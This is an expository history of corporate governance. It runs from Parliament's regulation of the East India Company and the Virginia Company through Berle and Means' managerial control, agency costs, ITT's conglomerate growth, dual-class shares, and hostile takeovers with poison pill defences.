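In July 1772 the directors admitted that the company was more than £1 million short of its immediate needs. In August the chairman and deputy chairman asked the prime minister, Lord North, for help. Parliament had debated its rights over the company for years, and it could now set terms because the company needed a loan.

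### The Regulating Act of 1773

The British government could have taken charge much earlier. In January 1759 Clive wrote to the minister William Pitt the Elder that the company could not manage so large a dominion and that the Crown should take it. Pitt was interested, but the company's charter had twenty years to run, and judges seemed to think the territory belonged to the company. He also feared that India's revenues would make the Crown rich enough to endanger liberty at home. Clive's representative warned him that if the state did nothing, the company would in time secure the territory for itself.

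Pitt's fear helps explain the long delay. Whoever controlled the company would control an enormous income and thousands of well-paid jobs. Many members of Parliament preferred to leave the company badly run rather than risk a king who could govern without Parliament.

In 1773 the company asked for a loan of £1.5 million, and Parliament passed one act about the money and another, the Regulating Act, about how the company should be run. UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* says the loan was given in return for recognition of the state's ultimate authority over the territory. Chandra shows that this authority was less settled. North suggested that the territory belonged to the state, but stopped pressing the point after the politician Edmund Burke and others objected that this violated the company's charter.

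The Regulating Act tried to repair all three levels of control. Shareholders now had to have held £1,000 of stock for at least a year to vote. Larger shareholders received extra votes, beginning with a second for £3,000. *A list of the names*, a register of voters from 1795, marks each person with one to four stars to show how many votes they had.

Directors would serve for four years, with a quarter of the seats falling vacant each year, so they no longer had to stand for election every spring. Nobody who had worked in India could become a director within two years of coming home. A governor-general and four councillors in Bengal would have authority over the company's other two provinces, Bombay and Madras. Parliament named the first five men. The act also created a royal court in Calcutta and required the directors to show ministers the letters they received from India.

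Chandra finds a gap in almost every clause. Shareholders still voted by secret ballot. Men back from India could not become directors at once, but they could buy stock and use their votes to influence the directors. By 1783 they made up a large part of the General Court. Ministers saw the letters from India, but until 1781 they did not see the replies before the directors sent them.

Warren Hastings, the governor-general in Calcutta, could not overrule his council, and Parliament had chosen its members partly to restrain him. He and the council quarrelled for years. The royal court also clashed with the company's own courts, because nobody had defined the royal court's powers. Chandra approves of only one of the changes, the longer terms for directors, which gave them time to learn the work and reduced intrigue.

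### Pitt's India Act and the Board of Control

The House of Commons learned how little control it had over the Company when it tried to remove Hastings. After two committees reported in the early 1780s on misgovernment and war in India, the Commons resolved that he should come home. The directors agreed, but Hastings stayed because the shareholders refused.

In 1783 the minister Charles James Fox proposed taking control of the company away from its shareholders. Seven commissioners, chosen by Parliament for the first four years, would run its territories and trade and could appoint or dismiss any of its officers. Burke, who had defended the charter ten years earlier, helped write the bill. Chandra thinks only a measure this sweeping could have dealt with the situation. Opponents objected that it would give seven politicians control of all the company's jobs. The House of Lords rejected the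 bill after King George III let it be known that he opposed it, and the government fell.

The next prime minister, William Pitt the Younger, avoided that objection with his India Act of 1784, which left the company with its trade, its directors and the right to nominate its officials. The act placed a Board of Control above the directors, made up of six government appointees who could supervise and direct the company's policy on government, war and revenue in India. Once the board had approved a decision of the directors, the General Court could no longer overturn it, so the shareholders could no longer protect a governor whom both ministers and directors wanted to remove.

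This was the most effective of the reforms, and it came 27 years after Plassey. The system lasted until 1858 with few changes, partly because it gave the state the control over policy it most needed while leaving the company's directors what they most valued. Messages still took as long to reach India, which limited London's control, as Wellesley's wars soon showed. The act also gave two bodies overlapping powers, and they argued about appointments, the army and trade.

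### The trial of Warren Hastings

Parliament also tried to hold company officials legally liable. The Commons impeached Hastings in 1787, two years after he had left India. Burke led the prosecution before the House of Lords on charges of corruption and of extortion from Indian rulers. The trial opened in 1788, and the Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795.

Distance hampered the prosecution as much as it had hampered the directors. The witnesses and records were largely in India, and by the verdict the main events were more than a decade old. The judges were politicians, and they lost interest. Hastings's legal costs nearly ruined him, and the company then gave him a pension. The trial did not remove anyone from office or compensate anyone in India, though later governors may have learned from it that they could be prosecuted.

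Ordinary discipline did become stricter. Choi's undergraduate thesis, *Corruption and Malfeasance as a Catalyst for East India Company State-building, 1784-1858* (2016), draws on company correspondence and finds that the directors sometimes pursued offenders even when this cost more than they could hope to recover. After a merchant captain reported a robbery on the Persian coast in 1843, the company spent a year finding out whether he had stolen the goods himself. Choi argues that such scandals also gave the British government a justification for extending its own power.

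### From trader to government department

Parliament used the regular renewals of the company's monopoly to take away its business in stages. The *East India Company Act 1793* renewed the monopoly for twenty years, after which Parliament could end it with three years' notice. In 1813, under pressure from manufacturers in the north of England, Parliament opened trade with India to other British merchants and gave the Board of Control more power over the company's finances. The company kept its monopoly of trade with China and continued to govern India.

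The act of 1833 also ended the China monopoly, and the company stopped trading. It went on governing India on behalf of the Crown. Shareholders received a guaranteed dividend, paid from Indian taxes. They still elected the directors, but their income no longer depended on how well the directors performed.

In 1853 Parliament renewed the company's powers without a fixed term, so Parliament could end them whenever it chose. It also added Crown-appointed directors and replaced the directors' right to hand out civil service posts with competitive examinations. Pitt had deliberately left the directors that right. After the act, the company still nominally governed India.

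A rebellion that began among the company's Indian soldiers in 1857 led Parliament to transfer the government of India to the Crown in 1858, a century after Clive had recommended it. The company survived as an office that paid dividends until Parliament bought out the shareholders and dissolved it in 1874.

The shareholders did well out of losing control, going from a bankrupt business to a guaranteed income and then a payment for their stock. British ministers gained an empire without having to take responsibility for conquering it. Indians paid for the wars, the administration and the dividends. Like the people of the Dutch colonies, they gained no say in their government when their rulers changed.

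### Why the Crown could close the Virginia Company

The English state had dealt with a failing colonial company much more quickly in the 1620s. King James I chartered the Virginia Company of London in 1606 to found a colony in North America, and the Crown revoked its charter in 1624. *The Dual Natures of Activism and of the State* (Hall, 2010) describes two shareholder revolts between those dates.

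In 1619 shareholders of the Virginia Company removed its chief officer, Sir Thomas Smith, who was also running the East India Company. They had received no cash, only a dividend of American land in 1616. Each shareholder had one vote regardless of the size of the holding, so Sir Edwin Sandys, a member of Parliament, could win power with the support of many small investors.

Sandys turned out to be worse. Year after year he sent settlers who arrived in autumn, too late to plant food, and many starved. The settlers spread out beyond the protection of their fort, and in 1622 the Powhatan, whose land they were occupying, killed 347 of them. Sandys hid the state of the colony from the shareholders and kept opponents out of their meetings. The merchants with the largest holdings could not outvote him, so they appealed to the king. A royal investigation in 1623 confirmed the main charges.

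Revoking the Virginia Company's charter was easy because few powerful people stood to lose by it. The company had never made a profit, its largest investors wanted it closed, and the king could govern a few struggling settlements himself. The East India Company of the 1760s, by contrast, paid dividends to thousands of people and £400,000 a year to the Treasury. It had an army, and its shareholders included politicians. Taking it over would also have changed the balance of power between king and Parliament, which had not been a concern with Virginia.

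The company's legal rights do not explain the difference. *'There can be no Partnership with the King'* (Bogart 2015) shows that under the East India Company's early charters the Crown could also end its privileges on two years' notice. James I and his son Charles I used this weakness to get money. They licensed rival traders, and in 1641 Charles forced the company to lend him pepper worth £63,283. The company recovered only part of its value. In 1624, the year the Virginia Company lost its charter, James offered to become a shareholder in the East India Company, which declined, saying there could be no partnership with a king.

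A state that can easily close a company can also easily rob it. Bogart finds that before 1689 the company's shipping grew more slowly when a new Lord Chancellor took office, which suggests that political uncertainty discouraged investment. The Dutch company's shipping showed no such pattern. By the time Parliament became a more reliable partner, the East India Company was much richer and harder to close. The best time to take control of its Indian government was probably around 1759, when Clive offered it to Pitt, before the revenues of Bengal had given shareholders and ministers so much to lose.

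## American corporations run by their managers, 1932 to 1980

By 1930, shareholders in many large American companies had no influence over who ran the business, even though they elected the directors, usually every year. Each shareholder held too few shares for their vote to make a difference, and the managers collected the other shareholders' votes by proxy.

Cheffins and Bank (2009), in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, trace how share ownership became scattered. Between 1897 and 1903, a wave of mergers combined local family firms into national companies, and the families took cash or a small stake in the much larger company. During the First World War, high taxes on top incomes led rich people to move their money out of shares, while campaigns to sell war bonds introduced the middle class to buying securities. By one estimate, the number of Americans who owned shares rose from half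 a million in 1900 to 10 million in 1930.

### Who chose the directors

The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means made the subject famous with their book *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). Means had already published the main figures in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931). He defined control as the actual power to choose all or most of the board of directors. He then tried to work out who had that power in each of the 200 largest American non-financial companies at the end of 1929, which together held nearly half of all non-financial corporate wealth.

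| Who chose the board | Share of the 200 companies | Share of their wealth |
|---|---|---|
| The managers | 44% | 58% |
| Someone using a legal device | 21% | 22% |
| A large minority shareholder | 23% | 14% |
| A majority shareholder | 5% | 2% |
| The owner of nearly all the shares | 6% | 4% |
| A receiver | 1% | Negligible |

The most common legal device was the pyramid. If an investor owns just over half of a company, and that company owns just over half of a second, the investor controls both with about a quarter of the second company's capital. The investor can then add more companies in the same way. The Van Sweringen brothers invested less than $20 million in a pyramid that controlled eight large railroads with more than $2 billion in assets.

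Companies under management control had no dominant shareholder. The largest shareholder in the Pennsylvania Railroad held 0.34 per cent of the stock, and the twenty largest together held 2.7 per cent. No director or officer held as much as 0.1 per cent.

At election time, a small shareholder in such a company could stay at home, attend the meeting and cast a vote that counted for almost nothing, or sign a proxy. The proxy gave the vote to a committee the managers had picked. In all three cases the managers' candidates won, so the managers in effect chose their own successors. The closest parallel Means could find was the Catholic Church, where the Pope appoints the cardinals who elect the next Pope.

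Shareholders who wanted to remove a company's managers had to pay to write to tens or hundreds of thousands of other shareholders, while the managers could charge their own campaign to the company. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr., one of the few shareholders who could afford such a campaign, tried to remove Colonel Robert Stewart, the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana. Rockefeller held 14.5 per cent of the votes, hired eminent lawyers and had one of the best-known names in America. Stewart had the support of the board, appealed to 16,000 employees who owned shares, and benefited from a 50 per cent stock dividend that the company declared during the contest. Rockefeller won with 59 per cent of all the votes, though both sides were still claiming a majority days before the election.

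Shareholders with less money sometimes revolted when managers had made themselves very unpopular. A minority group removed the managers of the Childs restaurant chain, whom it accused of trying to turn customers into vegetarians.

The figure of 44 per cent for companies under management control is much less reliable than its fame suggests. Means had reasonably definite information on nearly two-thirds of the companies and relied on newspapers and Wall Street gossip for many of the rest. Cheffins and Bank point out that only 21 companies clearly met his test for management control, which was that nobody held 20 per cent of the votes. He also counted some companies that he presumed their managers controlled, and others whose main shareholder was a company run by its managers.

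### Larner's count for 1963

The economist Robert Larner repeated the count for 1963 and found that 169 of the 200 largest companies, or 85 per cent, had no controlling shareholder. None was still wholly in private hands. Larner counted anyone with 10 per cent of the votes as a possible controller, whereas Means had generally required 20, so Larner was less likely to classify a company as controlled by its managers. Among the 500 largest companies, he found that 75 per cent had no controlling shareholder.

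Other researchers got very different results for the same decade. Philip Burch studied 300 large industrial companies in 1965 and judged that families probably controlled 43 per cent of them and managers 41 per cent. He counted a company as family-controlled if a family held as little as 5 per cent of its shares and had a member on the board. He also relied heavily on the financial press, which may have reported holdings that official filings missed.

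Cheffins and Bank suspect that with a 10 per cent threshold, most of the rival studies would have found that managers controlled a majority of companies. They are probably right, but no threshold can establish who controls a company, because a family with 6 per cent and two seats on the board may have great influence over the chief executive or none.

Larner also concluded that the change hardly mattered, because companies run by managers pursued profit almost as single-mindedly as before. A reviewer of his 1970 book, writing under the heading *Book Reviews*, found his count highly useful but didn't think the evidence supported that conclusion.

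### The theorists of managerial capitalism

In 1914 the journalist Walter Lippmann noted that the people running big business were salaried and that "the motive of profit is not their personal motive". For the next sixty years, writers argued about what did motivate these managers.

James Burnham, a former Trotskyist, argued in *The Managerial Revolution* (1941) that managers were becoming a new ruling class in the United States, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, and would replace capitalists as capitalists had replaced feudal lords. He expected state ownership to complete the change, but American managers were content with private ownership as long as the owners didn't interfere.

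John Kenneth Galbraith explained in *The New Industrial State* (1967) why owners might have no choice but to leave control to managers. Designing and selling a modern car takes engineers, planners, lawyers and marketing staff, each of whom knows something the others don't. Galbraith called this group the technostructure. A shareholder, or even a chief executive, who overruled it would usually be overruling people who knew more. The technostructure needed enough profit to pay a steady dividend and finance its own investment, because then nobody outside had a reason or an opportunity to interfere. Regular dividends had quieted the Dutch East India Company's shareholders in a similar way.

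Robin Marris turned the idea into a model in *The Economic Theory of 'Managerial' Capitalism* (1964). In his model, managers want growth because salary, status and security come with size. A company can grow faster by keeping more of its profits and by moving into less profitable business. Faster growth makes the shares more valuable up to a certain rate and less valuable beyond it. Shareholders prefer the rate that makes their shares most valuable, but managers push growth further, until the shares are so cheap that someone might buy the company and dismiss them. How much profit managers can sacrifice for growth therefore depends on how real the threat of a takeover is.

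The business historian Alfred Chandler thought the managers had earned their position. In *The Visible Hand* (1977), he wrote that railroads had to hire salaried managers to run trains safely on a single track and to keep thousands of cars moving. Manufacturers that brought buying, production and selling into one firm then needed similar hierarchies, and the founding families had neither the time nor the training to run them. Career managers preferred long-term stability and growth to the highest profit this year, and Chandler mostly approved. He later argued that British industry fell behind partly because families kept control for too long.

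Large firms needed professional managers, and these managers built some very efficient companies. But in 1929 Rockefeller wanted only to be able to replace the man who ran Standard Oil of Indiana, not to run the company himself.

### Thirty cents on the dollar

Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) showed that the problem starts as soon as a manager owns less than the whole company. A manager who owns all of it pays the full price of a luxurious office, but one with 95 per cent of the shares pays only 95 cents of each dollar spent on the office, and so buys a little more luxury.

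Suppose the founder of a company, who also runs it, would like an office that costs $100,000 more than one that would meet the business's needs. The founder would enjoy the better office as much as $40,000 in cash. As sole owner, the founder would bear the full $100,000, and so doesn't buy it. After selling 70 per cent of the shares, the founder would bear only $30,000, and so buys the office. The other shareholders lose $70,000.

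If the buyers expect this waste, however, they know the company will be worth $9.9 million, so they offer 70 per cent of that, or $6.93 million, instead of $7 million. The founder then has $6.93 million in cash and shares worth $2.97 million, for a total of $9.9 million. In general, if a founder keeps a fraction α of the shares and buyers correctly expect the company to be worth V′ after the waste, the founder's wealth is (1 − α)V′ + αV′ = V′, so the founder bears the whole loss.

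The founder has therefore lost $100,000 for something worth $40,000, and would gain from a believable promise not to buy the office. This gives managers a reason to accept audits and restrictions voluntarily. Jensen and Meckling define agency costs as the sum of what owners spend on monitoring, what managers spend on guaranteeing their good behaviour, and the loss that remains. They thought luxuries were probably a lesser part of the problem. A manager whose stake shrinks also has less reason to do difficult things like looking for new business or learning a new technology.

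In the model, the share price allows only for the waste that buyers expect, so people who bought before the managers got worse are not compensated for the extra waste. The model also describes a founder selling shares, and the directors of the Pennsylvania Railroad were in a very different position. Someone with less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the shares bears less than a tenth of a cent of each wasted dollar. Limiting waste then depends almost entirely on monitoring, which scattered shareholders have little reason to pay for.

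### Pay as a substitute for ownership

A board can try to recreate an owner's incentives by paying managers more when shareholders do well. Jensen and Murphy estimated in *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives* (1990) that an American chief executive's wealth changed by $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth, counting salary, bonus, stock options, shares already owned and the risk of dismissal. An executive who wasted $1 million of the shareholders' money would therefore lose $3,250. They also reported in *CEO Incentives* (1990) that executives' total pay varied no more than that of ordinary employees.

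*Are CEOs Really Paid Like Bureaucrats?* found that the link between pay and performance was very strong once researchers properly counted changes in the value of executives' shares and options. The two findings can be reconciled. In *Blockholders*, a survey of research on large shareholders, Edmans and Holderness (2017) point out that a percentage stake matters for decisions that cost a fixed sum, while the dollar value of a stake matters for decisions that affect the whole company in proportion to its size. The same is true of managers. An executive with 0.3 per cent of a $10 billion company pays only $30,000 towards an unnecessary $10 million jet, but loses $3 million if a bad strategy cuts the company's value by a tenth. Such a stake may therefore do quite a lot to discourage bad strategies, even though it does almost nothing to prevent spending on luxuries.

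Frydman and Saks (2010), in *Executive Compensation*, collected pay records for the top officers of 101 large companies from 1936 to 2005. They found that the link between executives' wealth and company performance was about as strong in the mid-1950s as in the mid-1980s. It weakened slightly in the 1970s and became much stronger after the mid-1980s. They doubt that executives had generally been paid like bureaucrats.

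Frydman and Saks's other main result is that the median pay of top officers, after inflation, hardly changed from the late 1940s to the mid-1970s, although the companies grew a great deal. Executives' pay rose sharply only in the 1980s and 1990s, and Frydman and Saks found no sign that supervision had been stricter before then. This is hard to reconcile with the view that managers simply looted these companies, since managers who answered to nobody could presumably have paid themselves more. Perhaps public opinion held them back, or they cared more about running a large company than about pay.

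### ITT under Harold Geneen

International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT) made telephone equipment and ran telephone networks, mostly outside the United States, when Harold Geneen took charge in 1959. When he stepped down as chief executive at the end of 1977, it had bought more than 300 companies. It owned Sheraton hotels, the Hartford Fire Insurance Company and the bakery that made Wonder Bread, and had for a time owned the car-rental firm Avis and the housebuilder Levitt. Annual sales had grown from less than $1 billion to about $17 billion. ITT had become a conglomerate, a company with many unrelated businesses under one management.

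Each step had respectable reasons. Cuba had seized ITT's telephone company there in 1960, and Geneen wanted more of the profits to come from the United States. American competition law made it hard to buy rivals, so a company that wanted to grow by acquisition had to buy companies in other industries.

ITT paid for many of its purchases with new shares, a method that made all the conglomerates of the 1960s look better than they were. Suppose a company has a million shares, earns $1 on each, and is valued by investors at twenty times its earnings, so that a share costs $20. It buys a duller business that earns $500,000 and is valued at ten times earnings, or $5 million, and pays with 250,000 new shares. The combined company earns $1.5 million on 1.25 million shares, or $1.20 each. Earnings per share have risen by 20 per cent although neither business has improved. If investors mistake this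 for real growth and still pay twenty times earnings, the share price rises to $24, and another purchase of the same value takes fewer new shares. The process reverses when the share price falls. Each purchase also created a new group of small shareholders.

Geneen kept very tight control over his subordinates. Managers had to defend their figures in front of him and their colleagues at long monthly meetings, and each subsidiary's financial controller reported to headquarters as well as to the local boss. Headquarters collected the subsidiaries' spare cash and decided where to spend it.

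Nobody supervised Geneen like this. He chaired the board, and the directors depended on him for most of what they knew. After he had left, he wrote in a 1984 *Fortune* article, "Why Directors Can't Protect the Shareholders", that most boards of large companies were not doing what the law expected of them and could not have done it if they had tried.

Lyman Hamilton succeeded Geneen as chief executive of ITT in 1978, while Geneen stayed on as chairman. Hamilton started to sell weak businesses, and in 1979 the board dismissed him with Geneen's support. The next chief executive, Rand Araskog, spent much of the 1980s selling businesses anyway, and in 1995 ITT split into three companies.

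The state had more success than the shareholders in limiting ITT's growth. The Justice Department sued to undo the purchase of Hartford, and under a 1971 settlement ITT kept the insurer but agreed to sell Avis, Levitt and some other businesses. ITT also tried to use the state, offering the Central Intelligence Agency $1 million in 1970 to help keep Salvador Allende from becoming president of Chile, where he was expected to nationalise ITT's telephone company. Unlike the East India Company, ITT had no army, but Chileans had no more say in how it was run than Bengalis had in the earlier company.

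### Spare cash and the diversification discount

Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, gave a general explanation for this kind of growth. He defined free cash flow as the money left over after a company has funded every project that earns more than its capital costs. Shareholders want this money, but managers would rather keep it because it gives them power, their pay tends to rise with sales, and a growing company has more promotions to hand out. A company that finances itself also doesn't have to explain its plans to investors.

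Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Oil prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, so oil companies had plenty of cash just when demand was falling and the industry needed to shrink. They kept exploring, although what they found was worth an estimated 60 to 90 cents for each dollar spent. They also bought businesses they did not understand. Mobil bought a retailer, and Exxon bought an office-equipment company and a maker of electric motors. Jensen counts these among the least successful acquisitions of the decade, though he grants that bad luck played a part.

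His remedy was for companies to borrow heavily and give the proceeds to shareholders. Managers can promise higher dividends and later cut them, but a company that misses an interest payment can end up in bankruptcy court. Managers of an indebted company therefore have to find cash for the lenders every year and cannot spend it on empire-building. Debt restores some of the threat that shareholders lost when they could no longer withdraw their capital. It suits mature businesses with steady income, but it can ruin a company that has a bad year.

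Philip Berger and Eli Ofek tried to measure the damage from conglomerates in *Diversification's Effect on Firm Value* (1995). They valued each division of a diversified company as if it were an independent firm in the same industry, then added up the values. Between 1986 and 1991 diversified companies were worth 13 to 15 per cent less than this total. The gap was smaller when the divisions were in related industries. Berger and Ofek linked the gap to overinvestment and to strong divisions subsidising weak ones, which fits Jensen's account well.

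José Manuel Campa and Simi Kedia replied in *Explaining the Diversification Discount* (2002) that companies do not diversify at random. A firm in a declining industry has good reason to expand into others, and investors may already value it poorly before it does. When Campa and Kedia adjusted for the differences between firms that diversified and those that did not, the discount always shrank and sometimes became a premium. Their corrections depend on statistical assumptions that are hard to check, but they show that the 13 to 15 per cent discount does not measure the value managers destroyed.

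Shareholders did not clearly oppose conglomerates at the time. John Matsusaka found in 1993 that the share prices of companies buying into new industries in the late 1960s tended to rise when they announced the purchase. Opinion had changed by the 1980s, when bidders bought conglomerates to break them up. ITT's owners may have approved of its growth for years, but they had no practical way to stop it once they changed their minds.

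### How many companies really lacked a large owner

Holderness (2009), in *The Myth of Diffuse Ownership in the United States*, disputes the view that ownership of American public companies is widely dispersed. He collected ownership records by hand for 375 randomly chosen public companies in 1995, and found that 96 per cent had at least one shareholder with 5 per cent or more. In those companies the largest holding averaged 26 per cent. He also found that ownership was about as concentrated in the United States as in other countries. Becht and DeLong, in *Why Has There Been So Little Block Holding in America?*, take nearly the opposite view, and note that the United States largely lacks the parent companies and banks that supervise managers elsewhere.

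Cheffins and Bank accept that large shareholders are common but think Holderness overstates the case. A random sample consists mainly of smaller companies, where large stakes are more common, while Berle and Means wrote about very large ones. One study of the 500 largest American companies in the mid-1990s found that 61 per cent had no shareholder with 10 per cent or more. Another study of the 1990s found that about half of 1,309 companies on the New York Stock Exchange lacked a 5 per cent holder. Holderness's sample should have resembled that one, so company size cannot fully explain his different result. He may have had better data, because he read the filings himself instead of buying a database.

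Edmans and Holderness report that 62 per cent of the individuals with large stakes in the same sample were both directors and officers of the company. Such people cannot supervise the management for the other shareholders, because they are part of it. They have much more reason than Geneen did to avoid waste, but they are also much harder to remove.

Institutions that hold large stakes for other people have often stayed passive. A 1968 congressional report found that in nearly a third of 650 large companies, one of 49 big banks held at least 5 per cent of the shares in trust for its customers. Cheffins and Bank explain that a bank that disliked a company's managers usually sold the shares. It could be sued if it used customers' money to gain power for itself, and it could lose customers if its investments did badly. Some writers nevertheless concluded that banks had come to run American industry.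 More recently, Edmans and Holderness found that Vanguard, which manages funds for millions of savers, was the only 5 per cent holder in both Apple and General Electric. The votes of such institutions became important later, when activist funds learned to win them over.

Berle and Means were thus roughly right about the largest companies, but their account does not fit American business in general. Even in these large companies, managers' control was a matter of degree, and a determined shareholder with well under a fifth of the votes could sometimes win, as Rockefeller did.

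### Founders who keep the votes

Dual-class shares, which give some shareholders more votes per share than others, let a founder sell most of a company and still control it. They are older than the technology companies that now use them. In 1925 the carmaker Dodge Brothers sold common stock, four-fifths of which could not vote for directors, and the bankers Dillon, Read controlled the $130 million company by investing less than $2.25 million. People objected so strongly that the New York Stock Exchange refused to list any more non-voting common stock. It relaxed its rules in the 1980s, when managers wanted protection from takeovers.

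When Google went public in 2004, its founders kept shares with ten votes each, while the shares sold to the public had one. Facebook did much the same in 2012. Mark Zuckerberg casts more than half of the votes at its parent company, Meta, but owns well under a fifth of it, so in Jensen and Meckling's terms he bears less than 20 cents of each dollar the company wastes.

Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick compared American dual-class companies in *Extreme Governance* (2010). Companies were worth more when insiders had a larger claim on the profits, and less when insiders had more of the votes. The model predicts this, though companies where founders keep more votes may also differ in other ways.

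A company's age also seems to matter. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, follows companies whose shares carry unequal votes from their first sale of shares. Investors at first valued them more highly than similar companies with equal votes, perhaps because they trusted the founder's vision. That premium disappeared as the companies aged. The finding supports sunset clauses, a compromise some companies have adopted, which end the extra votes after a fixed number of years.

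A century ago, shareholders in some New York companies handed all their votes to a few trustees, an arrangement called a voting trust. State law limited these trusts to ten years. The Interborough Rapid Transit Company, which ran subway trains in New York City, wrote a five-year agreement that the trustees could renew five times without asking the shareholders, so they could keep control for thirty years.

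## Hostile takeovers and the defences against them: Airgas and the poison pill

In 1965 the law professor Henry Manne pointed out that shareholders too scattered to vote out a bad manager could still sell their shares to someone who would. He argued in *Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control* that badly run companies have cheaper shares than well-run ones. The further the price falls, the more a capable buyer can make by buying enough shares to elect a new board and replace the managers.

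Suppose a company has a million shares that trade at $60 but would be worth $100 each under better managers. Reason's *In Defense of the Corporate Coup* notes that a buyer has to offer a premium over the market price. If the buyer pays $80 a share, the old shareholders gain $20 million, the buyer gains another $20 million, and the managers lose their jobs. A buyer of the whole company keeps all of the later improvement, unlike a small shareholder who pays for a proxy contest.

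The argument assumes that share prices reflect the quality of management fairly well, but investors in the 1960s valued ITT highly for growth that came partly from the arithmetic of acquisitions. In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart identified a different problem. If a buyer offers $80 a share and shareholders expect it to raise the value to $100, each of them does best by refusing the offer and letting the others sell. When everyone reasons this way, the bid fails. The buyer's own managers may also want a larger company more than a better one.

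### The break-ups of the 1980s

A hostile takeover is one that the target's board opposes. The bidder usually makes a tender offer, a public offer to buy shares directly from shareholders at a stated price. Hostile bids were rare among large companies before the mid-1970s. In the 1980s the bank Drexel Burnham Lambert sold high-risk, high-interest "junk" bonds that let fairly small bidders raise billions of dollars. Browne and Rosengren's *The Merger Boom* describes how acquisitions became more common and their targets larger. Bengt Holmström and Steven Kaplan wrote in 2001 that nearly half of all major American companies had received a takeover offer in the 1980s.

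Conglomerates attracted hostile bidders because their businesses were often worth more sold separately than together. In 1986 the British company Hanson Trust paid about $930 million in a hostile takeover of SCM, which made typewriters, paint, food, paper and chemicals. It recovered roughly that sum by selling the paint, food and paper businesses, and still owned the typewriter business and most of the chemicals business.

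Sanjai Bhagat, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny studied 62 hostile contests from 1984 to 1986 and found that most of the businesses that changed hands ended up with companies in the same industry. Layoffs were common, but the savings from them explained only a modest part of the premiums that bidders paid.

The most famous deal of the period was the buyout of RJR Nabisco, which sold cigarettes and biscuits. In October 1988, when its shares traded at about $56, its chief executive, Ross Johnson, proposed to buy the company with borrowed money at $75 a share. He evidently thought he could make the business worth much more once he owned it. The directors held an auction, and the buyout firm Kohlberg Kravis Roberts won at $109 a share, or about $25 billion. Shareholders nearly doubled their money in six weeks. Kohlberg Kravis Roberts earned a poor return, and holders of the company's existing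 bonds lost heavily because the new debt made repayment less certain.

Shareholders of target companies gained in most takeovers of the time, typically receiving about 30 per cent more than the previous share price. The gains to bidders were much less clear. *Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?*, a review of the empirical research, concludes that hostile takeovers produced no meaningful benefits by disciplining poor managers. That seems too strong for the break-ups of conglomerates, which undid acquisitions that shareholders had been unable to stop. But the premium paid to a target's shareholders does not prove that the company was run better afterwards, since some of it may have come at the expense of the buyer's shareholders, lenders or employees.

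### How a poison pill works

Some bidders in the early 1980s put shareholders under pressure with two-tier offers. For example, a bidder for a company worth $55 a share might offer $60 in cash for 51 per cent of the shares and announce that everyone else will later receive bonds worth $40 a share. The average price is about $50, but a shareholder who refuses to sell may get only $40, so everyone has a reason to accept an offer that almost nobody likes. The tactic solves Grossman and Hart's problem by penalising shareholders who hold out.

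Directors had little power to stop a hostile tender offer. A merger needs the board's approval by law, but a tender offer goes straight to the shareholders. In 1982 the lawyer Martin Lipton devised the poison pill, which gives the board a veto over tender offers too.

In a poison pill, the board issues a right with every share, without a shareholder vote. The rights have no effect until somebody buys more than a set proportion of the company, often 15 or 20 per cent. Every shareholder except that buyer can then buy new shares at a steep discount.

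In a simple example, a company has 100 shares at $50 each, worth $5,000 in all. A bidder acquires 20 of them, worth $1,000, and triggers the pill. Each of the other 80 shares carries the right to buy four new ones at $25 each. If the holders use all their rights, they buy 320 shares and pay the company $8,000. The company is now worth $13,000 and has 420 shares, so each share is worth about $30.95. The bidder's stake falls from 20 per cent to 4.8 per cent, and its value from $1,000 to about $619.

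The other shareholders have paid $8,000 and now hold 400 shares worth $12,381. Their net position has improved from $4,000 to $4,381, so they have gained the $381 that the bidder lost. Control has also become more expensive, because the bidder now needs 191 more shares for a majority, up from 31 before the pill took effect.

More generally, suppose *N* shares trade at price *P*, the bidder holds *b* of them, and each other share carries the right to buy *k* new ones at price *s*. Once these rights are exercised, the share price is (*NP* + *k*(*N* − *b*)*s*) / (*N* + *k*(*N* − *b*)). A board can make the bidder's loss as large as it likes by offering more new shares or a lower price.

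Bidders almost never trigger a poison pill. One exception was the software company Trilogy, which deliberately triggered the pill at its competitor Selectica in 2008, and whose stake fell from 6.7 to 3.3 per cent. A pill usually makes the bidder negotiate, because the board can cancel the rights at any time for a trivial sum.

A bidder who cannot persuade the board can try to replace it. If all the directors stand for election every year, one proxy contest is enough to elect a new board, which can cancel the pill. On a staggered board with nine members, only three seats come up each year. For a majority, the bidder has to win three, wait a year, and win three more, as Open Casebook's *Current US Debate (2016)* explains. It also has to keep its financing in place during that time, and the economy, the target's profits or its own shareholders' patience may change. *Activism and the Move toward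 Annual Director Elections* (2012) reported that no bidder had ever gained a majority on a staggered board by voting out its directors.

### What the Delaware courts allowed

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so its judges decided what a board could do to resist a takeover. In *Moran v. Household International* (1985), the state's Supreme Court upheld the pill. It reasoned that bidders could still get around a pill by replacing the board, and Household's directors all stood for election every year. The court warned that a board could not arbitrarily refuse to cancel the rights once a bidder made a real offer.

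*Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum*, decided the same year, set the test for such refusals. The investor T. Boone Pickens had made a two-tier bid for the oil company Unocal, which responded by offering to buy back shares at a high price from everyone except Pickens's company. The court allowed this, but reasoned that directors resisting a bid might be protecting their own jobs. It therefore required them to show that they had reasonable grounds, after a proper investigation, to see the bid as a threat to the company, and that their response was reasonable in relation to that threat.

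In *Revlon* (1986), the directors had agreed to sell the cosmetics company to a friendly buyer and had given that buyer advantages over the hostile bidder, Ronald Perelman. The court ruled for Perelman, holding that once directors decide to sell a company, they have to seek the best price.

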